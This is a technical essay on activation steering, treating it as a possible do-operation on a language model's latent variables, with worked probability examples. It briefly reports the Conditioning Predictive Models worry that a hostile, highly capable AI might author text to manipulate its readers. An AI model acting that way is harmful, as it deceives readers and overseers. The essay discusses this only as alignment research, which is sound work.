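# Activation steering as direct intervention on a predictor's latent variables

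## Prompts as observations and steering as a change to internal activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside the network while it runs. The prompt and the trained weights stay the same. Researchers have used steering to shift a model's topic, tone, truthfulness and persona, often by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state.

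A language model is a predictor, meaning a model trained to predict observations (here, text) from earlier observations. Good prediction often depends on facts the text doesn't state. For example, a letter that mentions ration books and the blackout probably dates from the 1940s, and a model that infers this will predict different words in the next paragraph than it would for a letter about phone chargers. The year of writing is a latent variable, a hidden fact about the simulated world or the text's author that the predictor must infer. The speaker's identity and honesty are also latent variables.

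A prompt provides evidence about such hidden facts. Steering changes the internal state that may represent them, and the effect of that change is not obvious. Suppose a researcher finds the part of the state that represents the year and changes it from 1943 to 2023 while the model is reading the letter. The model might continue as if the letter had contained one more clue, to be weighed against the ration books. It might instead continue as if the year were 2023, regardless of the ration books. Or it might do something that corresponds to neither. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an account of what a prompt does to a predictor and some detail about where in the network a hidden fact could be represented.

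### The predictor and its camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from a thought experiment in which an AI system learns to predict what a security camera will show. The camera points at a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens so that the picture looks unchanged. A good predictor may well represent the theft internally, because things outside the frame can affect later frames, but it outputs only camera images.

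They treat such a predictor as a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each variable given the ones that point to it. Some of the variables describe the world: the diamond, the thief, the wall the camera hangs on. The camera is also part of the network and depends on only a few of these variables. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that leads from the world to the training text. People write things, websites publish them, a scraper collects some of the pages, and a filter discards some of those. Unlike camera frames, which arrive in order, training text comes from many dates mixed together, so the date is one more hidden variable for the model to estimate.

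A prompt enters this picture as something the camera has recorded. The model infers backwards, from the prompt to the hidden states that would most probably have produced it, and then predicts forwards from those states to the continuation. In symbols, with z running over the possible hidden states:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(continuation | z, prompt) · P(z | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, P(z | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | z) · P(z). A hidden state z is probable given the prompt if it would have made the prompt likely and was plausible to begin with.

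Causes in the simulated world run forward in time, but an observation can change what a model infers about the past as well as the future. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of buried treasure. If we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that it was very probably in the ground yesterday. The news changes only our estimate of the past. What a model infers also depends on what else it knows. If a model with little information is told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he moved home to family. A model with enough information to know that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead.

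All this is an idealisation. Hubinger and colleagues offer the Bayesian network as a way to think about how a predictor would behave on unfamiliar inputs, and they list rival descriptions of language models, including a loose collection of heuristics. They also list as an open problem whether the internal structure of real models shows signs of such prediction.

### Observations and facts

A prompt can condition a predictor on the camera showing a diamond, but not on there being a diamond. Hubinger and colleagues call the first kind of condition an observation conditional. The predictor gets an observation and has to infer the fact from it. To make the predictor assume a fact, one has to find observations that imply it. Labelling every training document with its date and web address would help, but the labels are also observations, and someone could have forged them.

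In a small trial, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model continued with an article explaining that no single solution exists. When they changed the heading to announce a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model continued with a document presented as a full solution. A reader could not tell from the prompt or the reply whether this was also the best attempt the model could make.

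The gap widens as the observation becomes less probable. Suppose the observation is a finished solution to a hard research problem, dated today. A model might assign a probability of one in a million to researchers publishing a real solution this year, and one in ten thousand to a convincing hoax appearing under the same title (these figures are invented). Given that the document exists, the hoax is then a hundred times as probable as the real solution. The text may also be fiction, or a prompt that somebody wrote to extract an answer. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about the possibility that a hostile and very capable AI system wrote the document to manipulate its readers. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game played in 1990 suggested exceptional human players, but one played in 2022 suggests a computer.

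*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier essay that treats prompting as a choice among likely worlds, uses an example from Harry Potter fan fiction. Someone sets up a time loop so that the only consistent outcome should be a note from the future with the right password. The note may instead warn the reader not to mess with time, which is just as consistent and simpler to bring about, so the condition is met in a world nobody had in mind.

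More observations can rule out some of these worlds. For example, a prompt could add that the solution was still online a week later and that named researchers had signed endorsements of it. Hubinger and colleagues expect such additions to rule out fiction and parody. They are less confident about ruling out the hostile AI system, because its aim might be to produce convincing evidence.

Setting a fact directly would therefore be attractive. If we could set it as a fact that no AI system wrote the text, that explanation would be ruled out from the start, and no amount of suspicious evidence would bring it back. Hubinger and colleagues say they would be particularly excited by tools for intervening in a model's representation of the world, which could set the absence of other AIs as a fact or supply a counterfactual history, though they don't consider such tools strictly necessary. This kind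 of intervention corresponds to a do-operation in the theory of causation, which sets a variable from outside, so its value gives no evidence about its usual causes.

Steering might also elicit behavior that prompting cannot. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. An accurate predictor gives eloquent mathematical prose a low probability because its training text contained none, and perhaps no prompt will elicit any. Yet the network may contain mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics, and an intervention inside it might activate them together.

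### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

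An activation here is the vector the network computes at one layer and one token position. In GPT-2-XL, an older model common in steering experiments, it consists of 1,600 numbers. Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something from it and adds the result to it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers read from and write to, and that does no computing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

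Those numbers need not mean anything individually. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating the weights that read and write it to match, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than individual coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If v is a direction of length one and h is an activation, the dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v. If the hypothesis holds, it also indicates how strongly the concept that v represents is present.

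### Adding, clamping and patching

The commonest form of steering adds a vector d, the steering vector, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αd

The later layers then continue the computation from h′. The vector is the same for every input, but its effect depends on the activation it is added to and on how the later layers process the sum, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. Adding the vector at each new position maintains its influence throughout a response.

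Clamping fixes the component along v at a chosen value c, whatever it was before:

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

With c = 0, the formula deletes the component. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls this special case directional ablation and lists it as one of the two popular ways to apply a steering vector. Addition moves all inputs by the same amount and so preserves the differences among them, while clamping erases those differences along v. Clamping therefore seems closer to setting a fact.

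Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This second network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a list of millions, each with its own strength. They then clamped one strength, holding it at a fixed value. One of the directions was active on programming errors. When they gave the model a correct function for adding two numbers and held that direction's strength at three times its normal maximum, the model predicted an error message. When they gave it a function with a misspelled variable and held the strength at a large negative value, it predicted the sum that the code would have produced without the mistake. In both runs, the prediction contradicted the code in the prompt. That resembles a change of fact more than a change of evidence, although no ordinary text produces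 strengths like these.

Patching takes the new value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores an activation, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the model's own. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation matters for recalling where a landmark is. The narrower version replaces only the component along v. With A for the input that supplies the value and B for the one that receives it:

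h′_B = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

This is clamping again, with c read off from a real text instead of chosen by hand.

### Computing a steering vector from two groups of texts

The vector d has to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a contrast set: a group of texts that have some property and a group that lack it. A researcher runs the model on all of them, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, averages each group, and subtracts:

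d = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

This is the difference-of-means vector. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how each combination of layer and position yields its own candidate vector. The researcher then picks one.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each, and the property is being a favourable film review. Two favourable reviews give the activations (3, 4) and (5, 6), with mean (4, 5). Two unfavourable ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Two new texts, one lukewarm and one warm, have components along v of 2 and 7. The table shows the results of three operations on each text: adding d once, clamping the component to 7, and patching in the component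 of the favourable review at (5, 6), which is 7.8.

| Text | Activation | After adding d | After clamping to 7 | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | (2, 1) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5.48, 5.64) |
| Warm | (1, 8) | (4, 12) | (1, 8) | (1.48, 8.64) |

For the lukewarm text, adding and clamping happen to give the same result. The warm text's component was already 7, so clamping doesn't change it, but adding raises it to 12, well above the value for either of the favourable reviews used to compute the vector.

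Researchers applied this kind of arithmetic to image generators before language models. By 2016 they were shifting a generator's internal state along a direction that corresponded to smiling. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions turned to weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method for truthfulness that year. In December, Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged over hundreds of contrasting pairs to reduce noise, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). In a revised text of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner and colleagues withdrew their claim to have beaten every other method. In one of their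 tests, steering turned 35% of negative film reviews positive, compared with 25% for prompting, but the steered text was less fluent.

### The assumption that the model represents the fact and uses it

Steering a latent variable relies on assumptions, any of which can be false. It assumes that the network represents the hidden fact somewhere and uses that representation when it predicts. Steering with a fixed vector also assumes that the direction for a given latent variable stays about the same across a broad class of inputs.

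Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found that a model can represent information even when steering along that representation has very little effect on its behavior. People take different risks after a loss depending on whether it is still on paper or already settled. Walsh and Barkett computed a difference-of-means vector for this distinction in Google's Gemma 3 4B, using 756 matched pairs of prompts. The vector separated settled from open outcomes on held-out prompts. They then added it at several strengths while the model chose how much to bet on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean bet rose by about 7 francs at +50 and about 12 at −50, so reversing the vector did not reverse the effect. They steered at one layer and one token position, so the model could still use the same information elsewhere.

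Two other results support the same conclusion. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment with the best direction for changing it, and finds that they differ in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The better steering directions were closer to the difference of means. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks a model's features by how much a probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features the probe relied on most were readouts with little influence on the answer.

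The opposite failure is harder to spot. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change the output along a direction that the model does not ordinarily use. Suppose again that each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but changing it would alter the output. We patch from A into B along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The activations for A and B have components of about 0.71 and −0.71 along v, so the formula adds (1, 1) to B's activation, changing it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The change in the second number alters the output, as if the patch had reset a variable the model relies on, even though that number does not ordinarily distinguish the two prompts.

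Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a real model, in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They argue that the residual stream, where most steering is done, is less prone to the illusion, and they found a direction there that the model really uses. They established this by running experiments on the direction's role in the model's computation, in addition to observing the changed output.

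## What a do-operation on the simulated world would mean

Even if a model uses a direction to represent whether the speaker in a text is truthful, pushing the activations along that direction could mean two things for the simulated world. The model might treat the speaker as someone who turned out to be truthful, or as someone whom an outside force made truthful. These call for different continuations, because people who turn out to be truthful tend to differ from others in further ways; for example, they may know more about their subject. The theory of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl makes this difference precise.

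### Observing, intervening and the counterfactual

Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, uses the example of a garden sprinkler to explain the difference. The season influences whether the sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Each variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance.

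If we see the sprinkler running, we can infer by conditioning that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained. If we turn the sprinkler on ourselves, we learn nothing about the season, because the sprinkler is no longer responding to it. Pearl writes this intervention as do(Sprinkler = on) and represents it by replacing the sprinkler's equation with "Sprinkler = on" and leaving the other equations unchanged. Only the variables downstream of the sprinkler (wetness and slipperiness) can change as a result.

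The same thing in symbols: if x is the variable in question, y some other variable, and c runs over the possible values of x's direct causes, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

The formulas differ only in the weights on the causes, because observing x changes how probable each cause is and setting x does not.

A counterfactual combines an observation with an intervention. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out Pearl's three steps for computing one. Abduction updates the probabilities of the background conditions given what happened. Action replaces the equation of the variable we want to change. Prediction then computes the outcome from the altered equations. The procedure reduces to ordinary conditioning without the action step and to a plain intervention without the abduction step. With all three steps, we can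 answer questions such as whether we would have slipped if the sprinkler had been off, given that we did slip.

### An example with a truthful speaker

In an example with invented figures, a simulated speaker's expertise influences both how truthful they are and how technical their answers are. One speaker in five is an expert. Experts are truthful with probability 0.9 and give technical answers with probability 0.8. For other speakers, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. Neither truthfulness nor technicality affects the other.

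Out of 1,000 speakers, 200 are experts, of whom 180 are truthful. Of the 800 others, 320 are truthful. Learning that a speaker is truthful therefore raises the probability that they are an expert from 0.2 to 180/500 = 0.36. It also raises the probability of a technical answer from 0.24 to 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.352, although truthfulness does not cause answers to be technical.

Setting truthfulness instead makes all 1,000 speakers truthful, including the 20 experts and 480 others who would not otherwise have been. The group still has 200 experts, so the share of experts stays at 0.2 and the share of technical answers at 0.24.

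An ordinary prompt does neither of these things, because it only shows the model text. Suppose the speaker in the prompt claims to be truthful, which truthful speakers do with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.6. Then 450 of the 500 truthful speakers and 300 of the 500 untruthful ones make the claim. It raises the probability of truthfulness only from 0.5 to 0.6, and the probability of expertise only to 0.232.

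| | Truthful | Expert | Technical answer | Claims to be truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything happens | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| The speaker claims to be truthful | 0.6 | 0.232 | 0.262 | 1 |
| We learn that the speaker is truthful | 1 | 0.36 | 0.352 | 0.9 |
| We set the speaker to be truthful | 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.9 |

The last column shows an effect of truthfulness. Its value rises to 0.9 whether we learn the fact or set it, so we have to tell which happened from the columns for expertise and technical answers.

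The gap between observing a variable and setting it can be far larger than it is here. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof for the extreme case, in which a common cause with probability p completely determines two variables. Observing one of them makes the other certain, while setting it leaves the other's probability at p, which can be arbitrarily small.

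The counterfactual gives another answer. If the conversation has already shown that the speaker is a liar, the probability of expertise is 0.04, because only 20 of the 500 untruthful speakers are experts. Making the speaker truthful from now on leaves that probability at 0.04, and the next answer is technical with probability 0.128. If truthfulness had instead been fixed before the conversation began, a remark that sounded like a lie would not be evidence about expertise (as long as such remarks depend only on truthfulness). The probabilities of expertise and of a technical answer would then be 0.2 and 0.24 again.

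It matters whether an observation comes before or after the intervention. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) criticises Pearl for notation that doesn't distinguish the two cases. In steering, this order roughly corresponds to the researcher's choice of whether to steer while the model processes the prompt or only once it starts generating text.

### Variables without causes

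If x has no causes in the model, there is nothing to average over, so conditioning and intervening both give P(y | x). Expertise has no causes in the example, so the probability of truthfulness becomes 0.9 and that of technical answers becomes 0.8 whether we learn that the speaker is an expert or make them one.

This limits which latent variables a researcher can use to tell the two operations apart. The year a letter was written is probably a poor choice, since little in the world of the letter determines the year. Truthfulness is a better one, because it depends on knowledge, incentives and character, which all affect the text in other ways too. The researcher also has to measure a cause of the target variable, or something else which that cause influences. If expertise affected truthfulness but not how technical the answers were, technical answers would stay at 0.24 under either operation.

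Whether a variable has causes also depends on who draws the diagram. Here, expertise has no causes only because the example leaves out schooling. When we test a language model, the relevant diagram is the one implicit in the model's predictions. A researcher can only guess at that diagram or estimate it from how the model responds to prompts.

### Three claims about steering

People who call steering an intervention could mean that it intervenes on the network's computation, on the model's belief about a variable, or on the variable itself in the simulated world.

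The claim about computation is trivially true, because a network is a system of equations in which each layer's activations depend on those of earlier layers. Replacing an activation deletes its equation, exactly as in Pearl's definition. Adding a vector alters the equation but keeps the dependence on earlier layers. In both cases the change comes from outside the network. But the claim doesn't even distinguish steering from prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) expresses the effect of an instruction in the prompt as an addition to the activations the model would have had without it. This addition is a complicated function of the instruction and the text so far, whereas a steering vector is usually constant.

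According to the claim about belief, steering changes the probability the model assigns to the speaker being truthful. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering in this way, and one version of the idea treats the vector as virtual evidence, an imagined observation that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The effect on the model's estimate of expertise could then depend on how the network is wired. If later layers estimate expertise partly from the representation of truthfulness, the estimate will rise, as it does after an observation. If an earlier layer has already estimated expertise, the estimate might stay at 0.2. That would look like a do-operation, but it would only reflect the order in which the network computes things.

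The strong claim, about the simulated world, is that the model continues the text as if something had fixed the speaker's truthfulness from outside while everything else in that world kept working as usual.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) draw a related distinction among three effects an edit may have. It may change the reported answer directly, change something that later computation responds to, or change a value that later computation treats as the value of a particular variable. They accept that an edit has the third effect only if the model then applies the right operation to the edited value, so that the same edit has different results when different operations follow.

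### Four tests for an intervention on the simulated world

If steering sets truthfulness in the simulated world, four things should happen.

A steering vector that sets the speaker's truthfulness should make the model treat the speaker as truthful, and this should show up in more than one way. Otherwise the vector may only favour certain words. Shih and colleagues checked for this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using steering vectors built by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads. They kept the task the same but swapped which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the swapped labels in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. If a steering vector changed the model's representation of which answer was correct, its effect should have swapped with the labels. It did not, and part of the effect stayed attached to the same literal label.

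**Its causes do not change.** Expertise should stay at 0.2. If it rises to 0.36, the model is responding as if it had observed that the speaker is truthful, which is not what Pearl means by an intervention. The rise isn't irrational, though. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops a reading of "if the speaker had been truthful" in which the usual laws hold and the causes would have been different, so a truthful speaker would more likely have been an expert. The rise also doesn't prove that the model inferred anything, because the steering vector might contain some expertise itself.

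The prompt for this test should contain no evidence about truthfulness, as the example of the liar shows. If the prompt contains evidence of lying, the unsteered model should give expertise a probability of 0.04. A do-operation that covers the whole conversation would cut the link between the lie and expertise, raising that probability to 0.2. A researcher could easily mistake this increase for a failure.

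**Everything that truthfulness influences should change** by the right amount and in a way that fits the rest of the text. In the example, the speaker should claim to be truthful with probability 0.9.

Shih and colleagues ran a version of this test in which they knew what should follow. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of that bit at one token, without changing the token itself, and checked the model's prediction for the next step. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edit but swapped in a different next move, the prediction changed to match, which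 would not have happened if the edit had only pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

**Contrary evidence cannot reverse an intervention.** Suppose the speaker in the prompt says something obviously false, and that untruthful speakers are nine times as likely as truthful ones to say such things. With no other information, the probability that the speaker is truthful falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the speaker's claim to be truthful had already raised it to 0.6, it falls to about 0.14. If we have set the speaker to be truthful, it stays at 1, and the false statement must have some other explanation, perhaps a mistake or a joke.

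In the state-tracking experiment, the model mostly followed the edit even though the list of moves and the written token still indicated the original state. But the task was narrow, and the researchers had trained the model to write down and use exactly this kind of state. They also measured only the edit's effects on later steps, not whether it changed how the model represented the earlier moves.

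One false statement is a weak test. If steering multiplies the odds of truthfulness by 1,000, the model's probability that the speaker is truthful will still be about 0.99 after one false statement, but it will fall to about 0.13 after four independent ones. A researcher therefore has to keep adding evidence to see whether it eventually outweighs the steering.

Establishing the claim takes more than one of these tests. If a steered model resists contrary evidence, steering is not acting like the ordinary evidence a prompt supplies, but a model that had learned for certain that the speaker was truthful would also resist it. Only the test on causes distinguishes that case from a do-operation. A variable without causes can't be tested this way, so an experiment on one can show at most that steering acts like a settled fact rather than more evidence.

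### Holding a condition true while the simulation runs

Pearl's equations describe a whole situation at once, but a language model produces its world token by token, and a speaker in that world can be truthful in one sentence and lie in the next. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) defines interventions for worlds that unfold in steps, which it models as programs that read and write variables as they run. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value at the start, then runs the program while ignoring every instruction that would write to that variable. "If A were true, B would be true" holds if, after an intervention that makes A true, B is true when the program stops. Ibeling and Icard note that Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors studied a similar operation on neural networks in 1991, which they called clamping a node.

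*Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) extends the definition to programs that flip coins. For each fixed sequence of flips, one runs the program under the intervention and records the result. The probability of a result is the share of all sequences that lead to it. A language model that samples its words is such a program, so running it twice with the same random numbers, once with steering and once without, gives two versions of a text that differ only because of the steering.

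Holding something true throughout a simulation can change other outcomes, even if it would have become true anyway. In an example from Ibeling and Icard, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would each like to help if Alf were in trouble, but not if the other is already helping. When trouble comes, each looks once, sees nobody helping, and sets off. So if Alf were in trouble, both would help. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were helping, Cam would stay at home, because the simulation makes it true from the beginning that Bea is helping. This can't happen in Pearl's equations, where fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.

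Something similar could happen in steered text. A story might have a suspect lie about a receipt, a detective expose the lie, and the suspect then tell the truth. By the end, the suspect is truthful and the detective knows about the receipt. If we hold the suspect truthful from the first token, the detective has no lie to expose, and the story develops differently. Neither version is wrong, so a researcher needs to decide when the suspect is supposed to be truthful before judging whether steering produced the right consequences. Ibeling and Icard acknowledge that attaching a time to each variable would remove the puzzle, but they think this is too much to require in general, particularly for programs whose inner workings we don't understand.

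Steering at every token resembles a do-operation but doesn't fully meet the definition. Adding a vector doesn't override what the network writes, so if the text lowers the representation of truthfulness, the steered value falls too. Clamping at one layer does discard what earlier layers wrote along the direction, but later layers can write the old value back. Attention can also retrieve the old value from earlier tokens if the researcher left those unsteered. To follow the definition faithfully, the researcher would have to clamp the direction at every position and at every layer from some point on, and even this would miss any copy of the variable that the network stores along a different direction.

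Shih and colleagues have some evidence on how much it matters whether a value is written once or held. They gave the models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer made sense. They then replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt with the one from a prompt whose examples were correct. When they did this at the chosen layer and every layer after it, both models preferred the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Replacing it at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of the improvement. It isn't very surprising that the repeated replacement worked, because it includes the last layer, whose activation determines the next word. The failure of the single replacement is more informative, because a single edit had been enough in the state-tracking task. Later layers in the translation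 task may have relied on the shuffled examples at other positions rather than on the one changed activation.

Another experiment added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all fourteen cases tested, this removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. In these cases the effect depended on the vector still being present, because adding it earlier had not produced a state that the model maintained without it.

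A program can also detect whether a variable is being held. Ibeling and Icard describe a check in which the program tries to flip the variable and then reads it again. If the value hasn't changed, something is holding it. Their definition therefore allows a program to behave differently when a condition happens to be true than when an intervention keeps it true, so even a perfect clamp wouldn't guarantee the continuation we would get from a speaker who was truthful without the clamp.

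### Being true and being made true

Conditioning and intervening are usually treated as two different operations on probabilities. Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, says that conditioning takes the probability distribution as given, while intervening changes it. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues instead that probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities, as long as we condition on everything we have learned. When we set a variable, we learn both that it has a certain value and that it was made to have that value.

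The probability of a technical answer is 0.8 given a truthful expert and 0.1 given a truthful non-expert. Averaging these with the original probabilities of expert and non-expert, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 0.24, the same as for the intervention. Every probability in the sum comes from the original distribution. Huber's general version conditions on the new value and on all the background variables that nothing in the model causes, then averages over those variables in the same way.

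Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, reaches this result by starting with a wider set of possible worlds, including some that break the original equations. In one such world, all the causes point to a lying speaker, but the speaker is truthful. If these worlds have some probability from the start, intervening amounts to learning that we are in one of the worlds the altered equations allow. Huber also shows that without any causal assumptions, there is no difference between being true and being made true.

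This means that an observation could imitate an intervention. Suppose a prompt says that a doctor has given the speaker a perfect truth serum. A good predictor that treated this as true would expect true statements but would not raise its estimate of the speaker's expertise, because the serum explains the truthfulness. In the example, the estimate would stay at 0.2, as it does under a do-operation. Learning only that the speaker is truthful would still raise it to 0.36, so the contrast in the table remains. But it is now a contrast between two pieces of information, and a prompt could in principle supply either.

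In practice the model may treat the serum as fiction, and even if it doesn't, enough lies later in the text would lead it to infer that the serum didn't work. A do-operation on truthfulness would keep truthfulness fixed regardless of what the text said.

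## Whether a steering vector changes one variable or everything correlated with it

Steering toward truthfulness may raise a model's estimate of the speaker's expertise simply because the steering vector also has a component that represents expertise. The usual methods for computing steering vectors make this possible, and it would undermine steering as a test of whether one variable causes a change in the other.

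### How correlations get into a difference-of-means vector

An activation represents many properties of a text at once. Subtracting the mean activation of one group of texts from that of another cancels the properties that are equally common in both groups and leaves the rest. Groups selected for one property almost always differ in others. For example, people who answer truthfully tend to know more about the subject, and they may also write longer answers and hedge more. Adding the resulting steering vector to an activation therefore adds some of each of these properties.

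The expertise example shows how large the share can be. Let T be 1 for a truthful speaker and 0 for an untruthful one, let E be 1 for an expert and 0 for anyone else, and suppose that the network adds a direction t for truthfulness and a direction e for expertise to everything else it represents, b:

h = b + T·t + E·e

In the example, 36% of truthful speakers and 4% of untruthful ones are experts. If everything else averages out to the same b, the two mean activations are b + t + 0.36e and b + 0.04e, so

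d = t + 0.32e

By the same rule, the coefficient of any other property that the network represents in this way is its share in the truthful group minus its share in the untruthful group. Technical answers make up 35.2% of the first group and 12.8% of the second, so a direction for technical answers would have a coefficient of 0.224.

This argument could fail at several steps. The network might not represent expertise at the layer and position where the researcher records activations, in which case the steering vector can't include e. Later layers might not use e. The directions might also not simply add, for example because the network represents truthfulness differently for experts and for other people. The remainder is then no longer a fixed multiple of e, but it generally doesn't disappear, because the two groups still contain different mixtures of speakers. The researcher can't do much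 about any of this, but can change the mixtures.

### Matched pairs

Suppose we pair every truthful expert in the contrast set with an untruthful expert, and every truthful non-expert with an untruthful non-expert. Both groups then contain the same share of experts, s. Their means are b + t + se and b + se, so the difference is t alone.

With s = 0.2, both averages weight experts and non-experts by how common they are overall, as the formula for P(y | do(x)) does. Matching the texts therefore keeps the correlation between x and expertise from affecting the vector, just as the do-operator keeps it from affecting the probabilities.

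Matching on everything would be a mistake, though. In the example, truthfulness makes speakers more likely to claim to be truthful (90% against 60%), so an intervention on truthfulness should change how often they make the claim. A researcher who also balances the two groups for the claim removes this effect from the vector, and the steered model will show it only if later layers recompute it from truthfulness. The table gives the coefficient of each direction in the resulting vector.

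| Contrast set | Truthfulness | Expertise | Technical answers | Claim to be truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 1 | 0.32 | 0.224 | 0.3 |
| Matched on expertise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Matched on expertise and on the claim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We want the middle row, and to get it we had to know that expertise is a cause of truthfulness and the claim is an effect. Nobody has a list of such causes and effects for a real model. We also can't balance the groups for a property we haven't thought of.

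Matching has a further difficulty because a language model has only the text. Its activation can carry at most an estimate of whether the speaker is an expert, whereas the calculation assumed that the activation records the fact itself, E. Suppose two texts share the same question and differ only in whether the answer is true. If neither text mentions who is speaking, a good predictor will put the probability of expertise at 0.36 after the true answer and at 0.04 after the false one. The difference between the two activations is then t + 0.32e again, because the model's own inference has reintroduced the correlation. To prevent this, both texts have to settle the speaker's expertise, for example by introducing the same chemist with twenty years in the laboratory, who answers correctly in one version and lies in the other.

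### Why the unmatched vector is not conditioning either

In one situation, adding the unmatched vector has the same effect as conditioning the model on the speaker being truthful, because the vector contains expertise in proportion to its correlation with truthfulness. Suppose the activation carries the model's probabilities themselves, and the prompt gives no evidence, so truthfulness starts at 0.5 and expertise at 0.2. Adding half of d raises truthfulness to 1 and expertise to 0.36, exactly the values that conditioning would produce.

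Now suppose the prompt has already established whether the speaker is an expert. Learning that the speaker is truthful then gives no new information about their expertise, but the vector still adds 0.16.

| What the prompt establishes | Expertise before | After learning that the speaker is truthful | After adding half the unmatched vector | After adding half the matched vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
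| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| The speaker is an expert | 1 | 1 | 1.16 | 1 |
| The speaker is not an expert | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

A value of 1.16 is not a probability, and its effect on later layers is unknown. Activations unlike those the model normally computes can themselves impair the model. With a value of 0.16, the prompt has established that the speaker is a layman, but the steered model behaves as if this were slightly uncertain.

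Conditioning depends on the context, while a fixed vector adds the same change to every text. If the prompt explains the speaker's truthfulness by a truth serum, truthfulness is no longer evidence of expertise, but the vector still adds the same 0.32e. That component reflects the average correlation between truthfulness and expertise across the contrast set.

A researcher can check this by writing in the prompts that the speaker is not an expert, steering toward truthfulness, and measuring whether the model's estimate of expertise rises. The estimate would not rise if the vector set truthfulness from outside or acted as an observation of truthfulness. A rise would therefore suggest that the vector also encodes expertise, or that steering disturbed the model in some cruder way.

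### Side effects across 67 behaviours

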